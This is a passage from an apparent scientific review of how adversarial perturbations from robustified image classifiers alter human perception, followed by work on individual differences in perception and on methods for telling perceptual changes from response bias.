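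These untargeted patterns mostly resemble a negative of the original object, so adding them lowers the object's contrast. Menn and colleagues call this masking. Targeted perturbations more often add features of another category, which the researchers call generation. Their test shows that people can recognise the patterns in isolation, but not that adding a faint version to the photograph would change what anyone sees in it.

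### Nine animals at 200 milliseconds

Gaziv and colleagues tested altered photographs of dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. The four models used to guide the changes were all ResNet50 convolutional networks. One had ordinary training and the others had adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, the experimenters made one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other animals. They used no human responses in the search for these perturbations.

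The 119 participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. After each image came a blank screen and then a ring of nine labelled buttons, in a new random order every time. Participants could take as long as they liked to choose. Each session also included ten trials with a plain circle or triangle, which anyone paying attention should get right. From these the experimenters estimated each person's lapse rate $\gamma$, the share of trials on which that person answered at random, and corrected the observed rate $\hat p$ of any given answer:

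$$p=\frac{\hat p-\gamma/9}{1-\gamma}$$

The correction matters little. At the average lapse rate of 4.9%, it turns an observed 57.6% into 60%.

People misnamed 11.6% of the clean photographs. Random noise with an L2 size of 30 raised this only to 13.4%, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Perturbations from the ordinary network had little more effect than the noise. At the same budget, untargeted perturbations from the network trained at 3 produced the 90% disruption.

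People gave the targeted wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. A better baseline is how often people give that answer to a clean photograph. If the 11.6% of errors on clean photographs were spread evenly over the eight wrong animals, each would receive about 1.5% of answers. The perturbation raised that to 60%, so it did much more than make the animals hard to recognise.

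The perturbation budget used to train the network affected how large a budget was needed for more than 10% of answers to match the target. A budget of 9 was enough with the network trained at 3, and 11 with the network trained at 10. With the network trained at 1, no tested budget was enough. An intermediate level of robustness worked best, which fits the pattern Srinivas and colleagues describe, although they didn't test people.

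Misleading people still took about twice the perturbation needed to cause the same disruption in a separately trained copy of the main guide model. Gaziv and colleagues see this as a remaining mismatch between the network and human vision, and expect better models to find smaller perturbations that work on people.

### Other photographs and longer looks

To check whether the search works only on photographs from the collection used to train the guide model, Gaziv and colleagues repeated the targeted test at a budget of 30 with other starting images. People gave the target answer 51% of the time when the starting images were photographs of the same nine animals from a different source, and 55% of the time when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media.

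The highest rate, 70%, came from images that started as random noise, although the results often looked unconvincing for some of the animals. Noise contains no competing object, and participants had to pick one of nine animals, so a rough resemblance could be enough to guide their choice. The 70% is therefore weaker evidence of a change in what people saw than the lower rates for real photographs.

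The method also worked for categories that weren't in the original set, such as koalas, octopuses and zebras. For these, the search used the network's internal description of an image instead of its category scores. The experimenters averaged this description over 60 photographs of the new animal, then changed the starting image to bring its description closer to the average. People chose the target less often than with the original categories, but their choices were still quite specific to it. Searches for two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird, often produced images that divided people's answers between the two. Searches for three at once usually failed within a budget of 30.

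In the supplementary test, the experimenters varied the display time from 17 to 800 milliseconds, and disruption stayed about the same from 100 milliseconds upwards. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the brief, masked displays that Elsayed and colleagues used. At 800 milliseconds, a person has time to move their eyes and look at several parts of the picture.

That test used untargeted perturbations at a budget of 20, so it doesn't show that the 60% targeted result would hold with longer viewing. It also doesn't cover unlimited viewing, where someone could study the image and work out how it had been changed.

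### A sensitivity that people share

These results all pool the participants' answers, but an average error rate as high as 90% still limits how much participants can differ. If some were immune and made errors at the usual rate of 11.6%, while everyone else was wrong every time, at most about 11% of participants could be immune. Most participants must therefore have been susceptible to at least some of these perturbations.

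The targeted average of 60% allows much more variation between people. The same images might work on everybody, or each image might work on a different set of people, but some images had as few as two participants, which is too few to tell.

Gaziv and colleagues take the 90% as a sign that most photographs are close to images that would change a person's answer, and the 60% as a sign that some prescribed categories can't be reached from some starting photographs. Both claims are about an average observer. They didn't tailor images to individual participants, so the study shows a sensitivity that people share but can't show that any one person has vulnerabilities of their own.

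### Do the perturbations draw the target?

Painting a crab over a picture of a dog makes it a picture of a crab. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, point out that when large changes are allowed, a person and a network may agree about the altered image because it has become a valid example of the new category. The correct label then depends partly on how the categories are defined, though it is still a factual question whether the perturbation contains visible parts of a crab.

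At a budget of 30, an optimised change probably affects what people see more than random noise does, because the search can arrange the same energy into an outline or an eye. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a study of brain responses, used a budget of 5 after a pilot test found noise of that size too faint for people to detect. If the two studies measure budgets in the same way, 30 is six times as large. It is also nearly eight times the limit Wichmann and Geirhos set for their banana-and-crocodile test, about 3.9 on this scale, so their conjecture that such tiny perturbations can't determine what people see still stands.

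Gaziv and colleagues included one baseline that bears on the objection. They blended each starting photograph with a random photograph of the target animal until the change reached the budget. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 goes 23% of the way from one to the other. A dog blended with a crab at that budget looks like a dog with a faint crab over it, and people still answered "dog". Blending needed a budget of 47 to bring 10% of answers to the target, while the best guide model needed 9.

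This rules out the idea that any change of this size towards the target would work. But a blend is a poor way to draw a crab, because most of the change falls on the background and it ignores what is already in the photograph. A skilled illustrator would find a curve in the dog's leg that could pass for a claw and darken it. The guided search may be doing much the same, and comparing it with a blend can't show whether it does anything more. A better test would give illustrators the same limit on how much they can change the image and compare their success rate with the network's.

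The forced choice adds to the uncertainty, because if someone saw a dog with claws and chose "crab", that answer would count as a success for the perturbation.

Even if the search does draw real features, the result is surprising, because most researchers had assumed that no change of this size could alter what people see in an ordinary photograph. But the presence of real features would weaken the comparison with adversarial attacks on ordinary networks, which add nothing that a person would recognise. If the altered image really contains a claw, reporting a crab is a fairly reasonable response to conflicting evidence, although Gaziv and colleagues call the sensitivity a "bug" in human vision.

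### Perturbations that help people

If perturbations from robustified models add real features of a category, they should also be able to make images easier to classify correctly. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, including Gaziv and DiCarlo, tested this in *L-WISE* (2024). They reversed the untargeted search to raise the network's score for the correct category. Participants saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 animals. Accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% on images altered with an L2 budget of 20, with larger gains for images that the network scored as difficult.

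Three standard photo-enhancement methods changed the pixels by more than this on average and had no significant effect on accuracy.

The researchers then used the perturbations for teaching. Beginners learned to distinguish four species of moth, four types of skin lesion, or benign from precancerous colon tissue. They trained on 128 images with feedback after each answer, then took a test of 40 unaltered photographs without feedback. The first block of 16 training images was enhanced at a budget of 8. The budget then halved with each block, and the last two blocks were unaltered. The full method, L-WISE, also began with photographs that the network scored as easy.

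Average test scores for moths and skin lesions, where guessing gives 25%, were:

| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, strongest first | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easier photographs, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Easier photographs, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced and easier (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

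Talbot and colleagues report that the margin by which participants beat guessing grew by 33% to 72% across the three tasks. The 72% gain was for skin lesions, where the margin rose from about 13 percentage points to about 22. Training also took 20% to 23% less time. But L-WISE did not score significantly higher than enhancement alone, and choosing easier photographs, which is simpler, did about as well as altering them.

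The score for enhancement alone is more useful evidence of what the perturbations contain. People who had practised on enhanced moths did better on ordinary moths, so the perturbations must have emphasised something that ordinary moths have. In one species, the search enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. In a melanoma image, it seemed to strengthen the irregular border and the mixture of colours. Enhancement may also have worked by removing distractions. In one photograph of an antelope, it nearly erased the buffalo standing behind. Either way, the guide model had found features that separate the categories. The same kind of model, when used to change a photograph of a dog so that it is classified as "crab", is likely to add features of real crabs.

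The enhanced images can also mislead learners. At high budgets, benign moles all became similar smooth blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. Most of the skin photographs show pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that the search could exaggerate the signs of melanoma on pale skin and lead learners to treat those signs as the general rule. They used one fixed schedule for all learners and suggest that adjusting it to each person's progress might work better.

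*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) uses similar perturbations to steer the activity of groups of neurons.

### Where robustified models stop resembling people

A search guided by a model can only find perturbations that change that model's answer. If people are sensitive to something the network ignores, the gradient won't reflect it and the search will miss it. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, measured how much networks ignore.

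Researchers recorded a network's internal activity at one stage of processing while it received a natural image. They then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the new image produced nearly the same activity at that stage. This new image is called a model metamer. It differs physically from the original but is almost equivalent to it for the network. If people were insensitive to the same differences as the network, they would put both images in the same category.

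Participants sorted metamers, which are images optimised to produce nearly the same response at one stage of a network as a natural image, into 16 categories. For ten ordinary vision networks, participants did well on metamers from early stages but fell to near chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Speech-recognition networks gave a similar result with sounds.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Metamers from the late stages of robustified models were still harder to recognise than natural images in every version tested. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant, so a more robust network is not necessarily a better guide to human vision.

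Metamers show that a guide model is insensitive to some differences that matter a great deal to human perception, which supports Gaziv and colleagues' view that their results are lower bounds on human sensitivity. Metamers don't prove that the model is insensitive to small perturbations that would change what people see, because they start from noise and usually end up far from the original photograph.

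Feather and colleagues also found that the metamers people failed to recognise were often unrecognisable to other networks too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, and combining several networks might make the metamers easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes a search that switches between networks every few steps. The paper reports that this search produces natural-looking, recognisable metamers even from late stages, where single networks still produce unrecognisable ones.

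Golan and colleagues compared models more directly, using images on which two models disagree. They call these controversial stimuli. For models $A$ and $B$ and two categories, say 3 and 7, the basic score of an image $x$ is

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(7\mid x),\ p_B(3\mid x)\,\}$$

The score is high only if $A$ is confident of a 7 and $B$ is confident of a 3. The search starts from noise and changes the image to raise the score. Extra terms in the score keep each model from also detecting the other's digit. People who view the image can't agree with both models, so their answers count against at least one. The experimenters don't have to decide in advance what the image shows.

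In the first experiment, 30 people viewed 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and rated how likely each digit was to be present. Ordinary networks often detected clear but conflicting digits in images that looked meaningless to people. The best predictor of human ratings was a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like and measures how well each could account for the image. A second experiment with 60 people used small photographs of objects. A network trained both to classify images and to model their distribution predicted people's judgements best overall, followed by two adversarially trained networks. On the controversial images alone, these three networks did not differ significantly.

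Robustified models are among the better stand-ins for people, but none of the models reached the noise ceiling, the best score any model could achieve given how much people's answers vary. Golan and colleagues estimated the ceiling's lower bound by predicting each participant's ratings from the average of everyone else's, and these predictions scored higher than every network.

This comparison also uses a single trained network for each model and tests how well it matches the average person. Golan and colleagues suggest training many copies of a network from different random starts and treating each copy as one individual. The copies' quirks might then resemble those of particular people, if people's quirks are consistent enough to measure.

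## How much do observers differ from one another, and how stable are the differences?

An image made for one person can work better than an image made for everyone only if people respond differently to the same images and the differences persist when they are retested. Two people who give different answers on a single trial may not have a lasting difference, because either of them might have answered differently a minute later. The first step is to separate lasting differences between people from this chance variation.

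### Four sources of variation

Suppose that many people see many images, several times each. Let $y_{ijk}$ be 1 if person $i$ gives the target answer to image $j$ on repetition $k$, and 0 if not. We can write each answer as a sum:

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+s_j+p_i+(ps)_{ij}+e_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall rate of target answers. The stimulus effect $s_j$ is how much image $j$ raises or lowers that rate across people, and the person effect $p_i$ is how much person $i$'s rate across images differs from $\mu$. The interaction $(ps)_{ij}$ is how much better or worse image $j$ works on person $i$ than those two effects predict. Trial noise, $e_{ijk}$, changes each time the same person sees the same image. If everyone sees every image equally often, the variances of $s_j$, $p_i$, $(ps)_{ij}$ and $e_{ijk}$ add up to the total variance.

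The table gives invented rates of target answers for three people. The averages for each person and each image are the same in both halves, and only the interaction between person and image differs.

| Person | Image 1, no interaction | Image 2, no interaction | Image 3, no interaction | Image 1, with interaction | Image 2, with interaction | Image 3, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
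| A | 70% | 60% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

Without an interaction between person and image, image 1 is the best choice for everyone and succeeds 60% of the time on average. Person A is easier to sway than person C, but that doesn't affect which image to choose. With the interaction, image 1 still averages 60%, but showing each person their own best image raises the average to 70%.

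The interaction between stimulus and person would be easy to miss in real data. In the second half of the table, it makes up 8% of the variance of single answers. The stimulus and person effects make up just under 3% each, and trial noise makes up 87%. An experimenter who shows each image to each person only once can't tell the interaction from the noise. The experiments on robustified models tested too few people per image to split the variance this way.

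### The dress

In February 2015 a photograph of a black and blue dress spread around the internet because people looking at the same screen disagreed about its colours. Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, surveyed 13,417 people online in two runs a year apart. In the first run, 59% said they had first seen the dress as white and gold, 27% as black and blue, and 9% as blue and gold. In the second run, the figures were 56%, 31% and 7%. Only about 1% reported that the colours kept switching.

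The leading explanation is that observers make different assumptions about the lighting. The light reaching the eye depends on both the surface and the light falling on it, so the visual system has to assume something about the lighting before it can judge a colour. Suppose a patch of fabric sends the eye 16 units of bluish light and 12 of yellowish light. If the lighting contained 20 and 15 units, the fabric reflects 80% of each and is white. If it contained 32 and 48 units, the fabric reflects 50% of the bluish light and 25% of the yellowish light, so it is blue. Usually the scene gives enough clues for everyone to make roughly the same assumption, but in this photograph the upper part suggests daylight and the lower part artificial light. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, add that the disagreement surprised people because they don't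 realise how far their judgement depends on an assumption.

Wallisch asked people whether they thought the dress was in a shadow. Shadows are bluish, so people who assume one should see a whiter dress. The share who saw white and gold varied with their answer by about 20 percentage points in the first run and 40 in the second. According to Live Science's *Remember 'The Dress'?*, four in five of those who assumed a shadow saw white and gold. People who assumed natural light were also more likely to see white and gold than those who assumed artificial light.

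Participants gave these answers from memory, long after they had settled on a colour, so the colour they saw may have produced their belief about the lighting rather than the reverse. For example, someone who sees the dress as white, though the fabric in the photograph is plainly not bright, may conclude that it must be in the shade.

Wallisch's question about sleep avoids that problem, because how people see the dress doesn't affect when they sleep. He reasoned that early risers spend more of their waking hours in bluish daylight and late risers more under yellowish lamps. Early risers reported white and gold more often, and reports also varied with the strength of the habit. But Wallisch didn't measure the light people had lived under, and sleep habits are a rough proxy for it.

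Other researchers used more direct methods. In *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, observers adjusted a sphere inserted into the photograph until it looked like a white sphere in that scene. When the sphere was in the foreground, people who saw a white dress tended to set it bluer than people who saw a blue dress, as expected if they assumed bluer light. *Dressing Up for a BBQ on a Blurry Street* (Martinovic, 2019) confirmed earlier reports that people who see white and gold are more likely to think the light comes from behind the dress.

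Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, scrambled the photograph of the dress to remove information about the lighting. They showed the scrambled version to 24 people who saw the original as white and gold and 24 who saw it as blue and black, and the two groups' judgements moved closer together. This is evidence that the lighting cues help cause the disagreement, although scrambling also makes the dress and its surroundings harder to recognise.

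The dress shows that two people can look at the same unaltered photograph for as long as they like and see opposite things, which no adversarial perturbation has yet achieved. Most of the difference must come from an interaction between the observer and the image, because the same people agree about the colours of ordinary objects. It is hard to predict which colours a stranger will see. Wallisch found that gender had a small and unreliable effect, and he cites a twin study in which genes accounted for about a third of the variance. The photograph, taken in a shop, divided people by accident and was not optimised for any particular observer. Wallisch noted that researchers had so far failed to produce another image that divides people as sharply.

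### Yanny or Laurel

In May 2018 a one-word recording divided listeners in the same way. The recording, from a dictionary website, was of a man saying "laurel", but many people heard "Yanny". According to *Laurel or Yanny?* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2018), the high frequencies in the clip resemble "Yanny" and the low ones resemble "Laurel". Someone who hears high frequencies better, or gives them more weight, tends to hear "Yanny".

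In *Factors affecting the percept of Yanny v. Laurel (or mixed)*, Leemann, Jeszenszky and colleagues (2022) played the clip to 974 Swiss German listeners. 62% heard "Yanny", 26% heard "Laurel", and 11% heard a mixture or something else. In an earlier sample of 532 people, whose ages and languages were not recorded, 60% heard "Laurel" and 30% heard "Yanny". Women in the Swiss sample heard "Yanny" more often than men (69% against 56%), and mixed answers were four times as common among people over 60 as among people aged 20 to 35.

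Some of the apparent difference between people came from their equipment. Listeners with laptops heard "Yanny" 76% of the time and those with Android phones 56%, though only 79 people used laptops. In an online study that ignores this, differences between devices could look like differences between listeners. The model that Leemann and colleagues fitted to age, gender, device and musical experience had an $R^2$ of just 0.05, so these four factors together explained very little of which word a particular person heard.

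Changing the recording has a far larger effect. *Immediate ambiguity resolution in speech perception based on prior acoustic experience* (Gwilliams and Wallisch, 2020) reports a survey of more than 7,000 people. Almost 90% heard "Laurel" with the high frequencies filtered out, compared with about 30% with the low frequencies filtered out. The strongest influence from a listener's own history was their name. People with names like Laura or Lauren leaned towards "Laurel", and those with names like Jenny leaned towards "Yanny". How someone saw the dress did not predict what they heard.

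The same listener can also switch between hearing "Laurel" and hearing "Yanny". Bosker (2018), in *Putting Laurel and Yanny in context*, played a spoken telephone number just before the word. Removing the high frequencies from the number made the word's high frequencies stand out more, and people heard "Yanny" slightly more often.

Most of this fits a simple model in which each listener has a threshold for how much high-frequency sound it takes to hear "Yanny", and the original clip falls in the middle of the range of thresholds. *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?* makes the same general point, that differences of degree in people's hearing can lead them to hear qualitatively different things. If the model is right, an experimenter who knew someone's threshold could make the smallest change to the clip that works on that person. But the change would shift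 everyone's perception in the same direction, so a large enough change would work on most people even if the experimenter knew nothing about them.

### Does one illusion predict another?

Michael Herzog's laboratory in Lausanne has repeatedly found that people's scores on one illusion are stable but poorly predict their scores on another. The studies include several by Grzeczkowski, Cretenoud and colleagues. These results count against a general suggestibility to pictures. If some people were simply more suggestible than others, most of the variation would come from consistent differences between people, and a few tests would identify the most suggestible.

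The latest of these, *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* (Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues, 2026), measured 13 illusions in 30 people. In the Ponzo illusion, for instance, two converging lines make one bar look longer than another of equal length. Participants adjusted one bar until the two looked equal, and the remaining difference in length measured the illusion's strength. They made each adjustment twice, and the two settings agreed well for every illusion except one involving brightness contrast.

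Most correlations between illusions were weak. The strong ones joined two versions of the same illusion, or two illusions in which a regular pattern seems to lose its details away from the centre of gaze. Unreliable measurement can hide a true correlation, since the observed correlation between two measures can't be expected to exceed

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}$$

where $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the reliabilities of each measure. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, even a perfect relationship would show up as about 0.63. Jastrzębowska and colleagues calculated this limit for every pair of illusions, and the great majority of the low and medium correlations fell well below it.

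Earlier studies had reported that people with a larger primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, are less affected by several illusions. Jastrzębowska and colleagues used the participants' brain scans to compare the strength of all 13 illusions with the size of four visual areas, and did not find this. Only one of the 52 correlations had strong statistical support, and it linked a larger area to a stronger illusion.

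With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so this study could easily have missed a weak common factor. Makowski, Te and colleagues (2023) used ten illusions in *A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor* and concluded that there is a general sensitivity to illusions. But *Influences of orientation on the Ponzo, contrast, and Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet illusions* reports slightly negative correlations among its three illusions, with the data about seven to nine times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was one. *Relationships among lightness illusions uncovered by analyses of individual differences* found three common factors within one family of illusions, those that affect how light a grey patch looks. These results conflict less than their titles suggest, because many weak positive correlations can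 add up to a detectable general factor that is still of little use for predicting one person's response to one illusion.

The low correlations both help and hinder tailoring. When people differ reliably on each illusion but the differences don't carry over from one to the next, much of the variation is an interaction between observer and illusion, which a tailored image can use. But an experimenter can't learn much about a person's response to one kind of image by testing another kind, and so has to measure the relevant response directly. People also differ mainly in how strongly these illusions affect them. Nearly everyone misjudges the bars in the same direction, whereas people see the dress in different colours.

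### Internal noise and the limit on prediction

Measuring one person directly takes repeated trials, because people don't always give the same answer to the same image. Psychologists call the source of this variation internal noise, and call variation in the stimuli external noise. If an observer gives different answers to exactly the same stimulus, the change must have come from inside the observer. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* applies this logic in its double-pass method, in which the experimenter shows the same set of trials twice and counts how often the two answers match. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, for example, the second 50 trials of each block repeated the first 50 in a new order.

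Signal detection theory turns this count into an amount of noise. On each trial the observer has some evidence $d+\varepsilon$ and gives one answer if the sum is above zero and the other if it is below. The part $d$ depends only on the stimulus and is the same on both passes, while $\varepsilon$ is new every time. Set the standard deviation of $d$ across stimuli to 1 and call that of $\varepsilon$ $N$, the internal noise. If $d$ is zero on average, so that both answers are equally common, the two passes agree with probability

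$$x=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1}{1+N^2}\right)$$

An observer with no internal noise always gives the same answer on both passes. One whose internal noise equals the external noise does so two thirds of the time, and one with overwhelming internal noise does so half the time. The last two figures assume that $d$ is zero on average. In most tasks it isn't, and an easy task makes even a noisy observer consistent. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* describes the usual remedy, which is to use the percentage of correct answers as well and solve for both the average of $d$ and the internal noise. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* puts the precision of such estimates at 10% to 20%, and gives reasons to think that more than two passes would not change them systematically.

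Self-agreement also limits how well any model can predict the person. Suppose someone gives their more usual answer to a stimulus with probability $m$. The best possible model always predicts that answer and is right with probability $m$, while two passes agree with probability $m^2+(1-m)^2$. Averaging over stimuli gives limits on $C$, the best agreement that any model could reach:

$$x\ \le\ C\ \le\ \frac{1+\sqrt{2x-1}}{2}$$

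The noise ceiling for one person is the highest accuracy any model can reach in predicting their answers, given that they don't always answer the same way twice. If someone making a two-way choice repeats their answers 75% of the time, no model can match them on more than about 85% of trials. The ceiling would be as low as 75% if they were certain about half of the stimuli and guessed on the rest. A personalised model that scores 74% may therefore have little room to improve.

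Golan and colleagues estimated a different ceiling, based on other people's ratings, which shows how well a model of the average person could do. A person can agree with themselves more than with others, and the gap measures how much lasting difference there is to exploit. In the second half of the invented table, a person matches their own earlier answer 57% of the time and another person's answer 49% of the time. In the first half, which has no interaction, the figures are 53% and 51%, and the small gap comes from the person effect.

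With recognisable photographs, the method can overestimate self-agreement, because a participant who remembers answering "crab" may answer "crab" again for that reason alone. Two passes in one session also can't show that a difference lasts, which requires testing the same people again later. *Same stimulus, same temporal context, different percept?* tested participants twice, 7 to 14 days apart, using dot patterns that people can group into lines in more than one direction. What people see in these patterns is biased towards what they saw just before and away from the stimulus shown just before. Both biases varied between people, and the differences largely persisted at the second session. An image chosen for one of these people might therefore work or fail depending on what came before it.

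The two dress surveys found similar percentages a year apart, but this doesn't show whether individuals' perceptions were stable, because each run described its participants as a group. In the first run, however, Wallisch asked people whether their own view had changed. Most said no, and those who had switched had mostly gone from white and gold to the dress's real colours.

### Photosensitive epilepsy

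The strongest involuntary response to an image that only some people have is a seizure, which flashing lights or certain patterns can trigger in people with photosensitive epilepsy. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* gives the commonly cited prevalence of 1 person in 4,000. Estimates of how many people show abnormal brain activity in a clinical test with flashing lights range from 0.3% to 8% of the population, but many of these people never have a seizure. Photosensitivity is 1.5 to 2 times as common in females as in males and most often begins around the age of 14.

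In 1997 a Japanese broadcast of the Pokémon cartoon gave 685 children seizures, according to *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*. Four years earlier, three British viewers had seizures during a television commercial. Japan and the United Kingdom soon drew up guidelines for broadcasters. The seizure was the first for 76% of the Japanese cases, according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, so most of those affected probably did not know they were at risk.

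Photosensitivity is also stable. *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof-of-principle trials* describes the abnormal brain response as repeatable enough to test new drugs on the same patients. In one long-term follow-up, 70% of people were still photosensitive. Few differences in ordinary perception have similar evidence of stability over years.

This proves that an image can strongly affect some people and have no effect on others, and that a person can be vulnerable without knowing it. It doesn't show that anyone can tailor a percept, because a seizure is not a chosen experience in the way that seeing a crab is, and nobody designed the broadcast for the children it harmed. In the variance split, this is a large interaction, but it differs from the one in the table, where each person had a different best image. Susceptible people mostly react to the same kinds of image,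 and the rest of the population reacts to none of them, so studying one patient's responses would add little to knowing that the patient is photosensitive. For the same reason, broadcasters can protect their viewers with a single set of rules, which wouldn't work if every susceptible person had a different trigger.

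## How can an effect on one person be shown to be real?

Suppose an experimenter alters a photograph of a dog for one participant, Anna, and she answers "crab". She may have seen a crab, but she may also have become more inclined to say "crab" or guessed what the experimenter was hoping for, or the image may have been the one in a large batch that got this answer by chance. Even if she did see a crab, the same image might have worked on anyone. Some of these effects average out across many participants, but an experiment on one person has to be designed to rule them out.

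### Readier to say "crab", or seeing more of one

Signal detection theory separates how well an observer tells two stimuli apart from how ready the observer is to give one of the answers. Anna views the altered photograph 100 times and the original 100 times, in random order, and says each time whether she sees a crab. Saying "crab" to the altered photograph is a hit, and saying it to the original is a false alarm. If $H$ and $F$ are the rates of hits and false alarms, her sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$ are

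$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so $z(50\%)$ is 0 and $z(16\%)$ is about −1. A high criterion means Anna is reluctant to say "crab".

| Session | "Crab" to the altered photograph | "Crab" to the original | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| Anna is readier to say "crab" | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
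| The altered photograph looks more like a crab | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |

An experimenter who counted only Anna's answers to the altered photograph would find the same rise, from 16% to 50%, in both later sessions. The false alarms show that in one of those sessions she says "crab" more often to everything.

The criterion $c$ also drops in the last row, although Anna is no more willing to say "crab" than before. The formula measures $c$ from the midpoint between the two stimuli, and that midpoint moved because the altered photograph now looks more like a crab. So a change in $c$ doesn't prove that someone's willingness has changed. A sensitivity of 1 doesn't prove that Anna sees a crab either, because she might say "crab" whenever a photograph looks grainy. The comparison photograph should therefore have a perturbation of the same size, either flipped or aimed at another animal.

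People can imitate a change in perception by adopting a rule for guessing. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* describes a task in which observers judged whether the middle one of three blobs lay above or below the line through the other two. When they answered "up" every time they were unsure, the curve relating their answers to the blob's position moved sideways but kept its slope. A real change in where the blob appeared to be could have produced the same shift in the curve.

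The same ambiguity affects comparisons between people. *Susceptibility to Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer illusions in autistic children* argues that every earlier study did not separate the strength of the illusion from the participant's criterion for reporting it, including the studies that reported autistic people to be less susceptible to visual illusions.

### Asking people to reproduce what they saw

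Suppose someone is watching for a faint light in a dark room, and the experimenter starts to charge a large penalty for every missed light. The person then reports more lights, including some that weren't there. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey at a conference on consciousness in which two thirds of those asked said that the person does not see more lights. There was little experimental evidence either way, so the researchers designed a test.

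Participants saw a line and learned only after it disappeared whether they had to judge it as longer or shorter than a reference line, or adjust a new line to match it. The experimenters biased the judgements in three ways: by adding the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make a line look longer or shorter than it is; by showing more lines of one kind; and by penalising one kind of error more heavily. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations.

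| Source of bias | Effect on judgements | Effect on reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer arrowheads | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| More lines of one kind | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Heavier penalty for one error | 1.08 | −0.12 |

All three shifted the criterion, but only the illusion changed the lines people drew. This is good evidence that a shift in criterion can come from perception or from strategy, and that researchers can't tell which from the judgements alone. They sometimes use other evidence to decide. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination*, for example, treats a shift in criterion as perceptual because an asymmetry in brain activity accompanied it.

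An experimenter could give Anna a slider that fades a real crab into the original photograph, and ask her to stop when the image matches what she just saw. If she adds more of the crab after seeing the altered photograph than after seeing a control, her answer reflects more than a habit of saying "crab".

Response times are a less reliable guide. In follow-up experiments by Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues, penalties and uneven numbers of lines biased mainly the fastest judgements, while the illusion biased fast and slow ones about equally. In the brief-glimpse experiment of 2018, participants couldn't lean towards the targeted answer in advance, because they couldn't know which answer a given photograph was aimed at. Yet the bias there also appeared mostly in fast answers, a pattern that might otherwise suggest strategy. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues warn that response times aren't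 enough to identify the source of a bias.

Confidence ratings looked more promising. Gallagher, Suddendorf and Arnold (2019), in *Confidence as a diagnostic tool for perceptual aftereffects*, compared the point on a scale of stimuli where people give both answers equally often with the point where they feel least sure. A change in perception should move both points, while a change in strategy should mainly move the first. *Negative affect interacts with perceptual affective biases* applies this test to faces. After looking at one expression for a while, people judge the next face as less like it. For this effect, both points moved together, which the paper takes as evidence of a change in perception.

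Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) then checked the test against their reproduction task in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, with 204 people in the analysis. All three sources of bias moved the point of least confidence, including the two that left reproduced length unchanged. Caziot and Mamassian (2021) had also found, in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, that confidence follows people's answers whatever the cause of the bias. So if Anna says "crab" and is sure of it, her confidence adds little to the answer itself. The relative sizes of the shifts still provide some information, because the illusion moved the point of least confidence more than it moved judgements, while the other two sources did the opposite.

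Many real effects probably combine a change in how people process images with a change in how they decide on an answer. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* estimates that looking at happy or sad faces changes both how people process later faces and how much evidence they need before answering. The change in processing was larger. The change in evidence needed shrank when the experimenters chose faces for each participant so that both answers were about equally common. Experimenters could easily do the same in a test of altered photographs.

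### The best of 200 useless images

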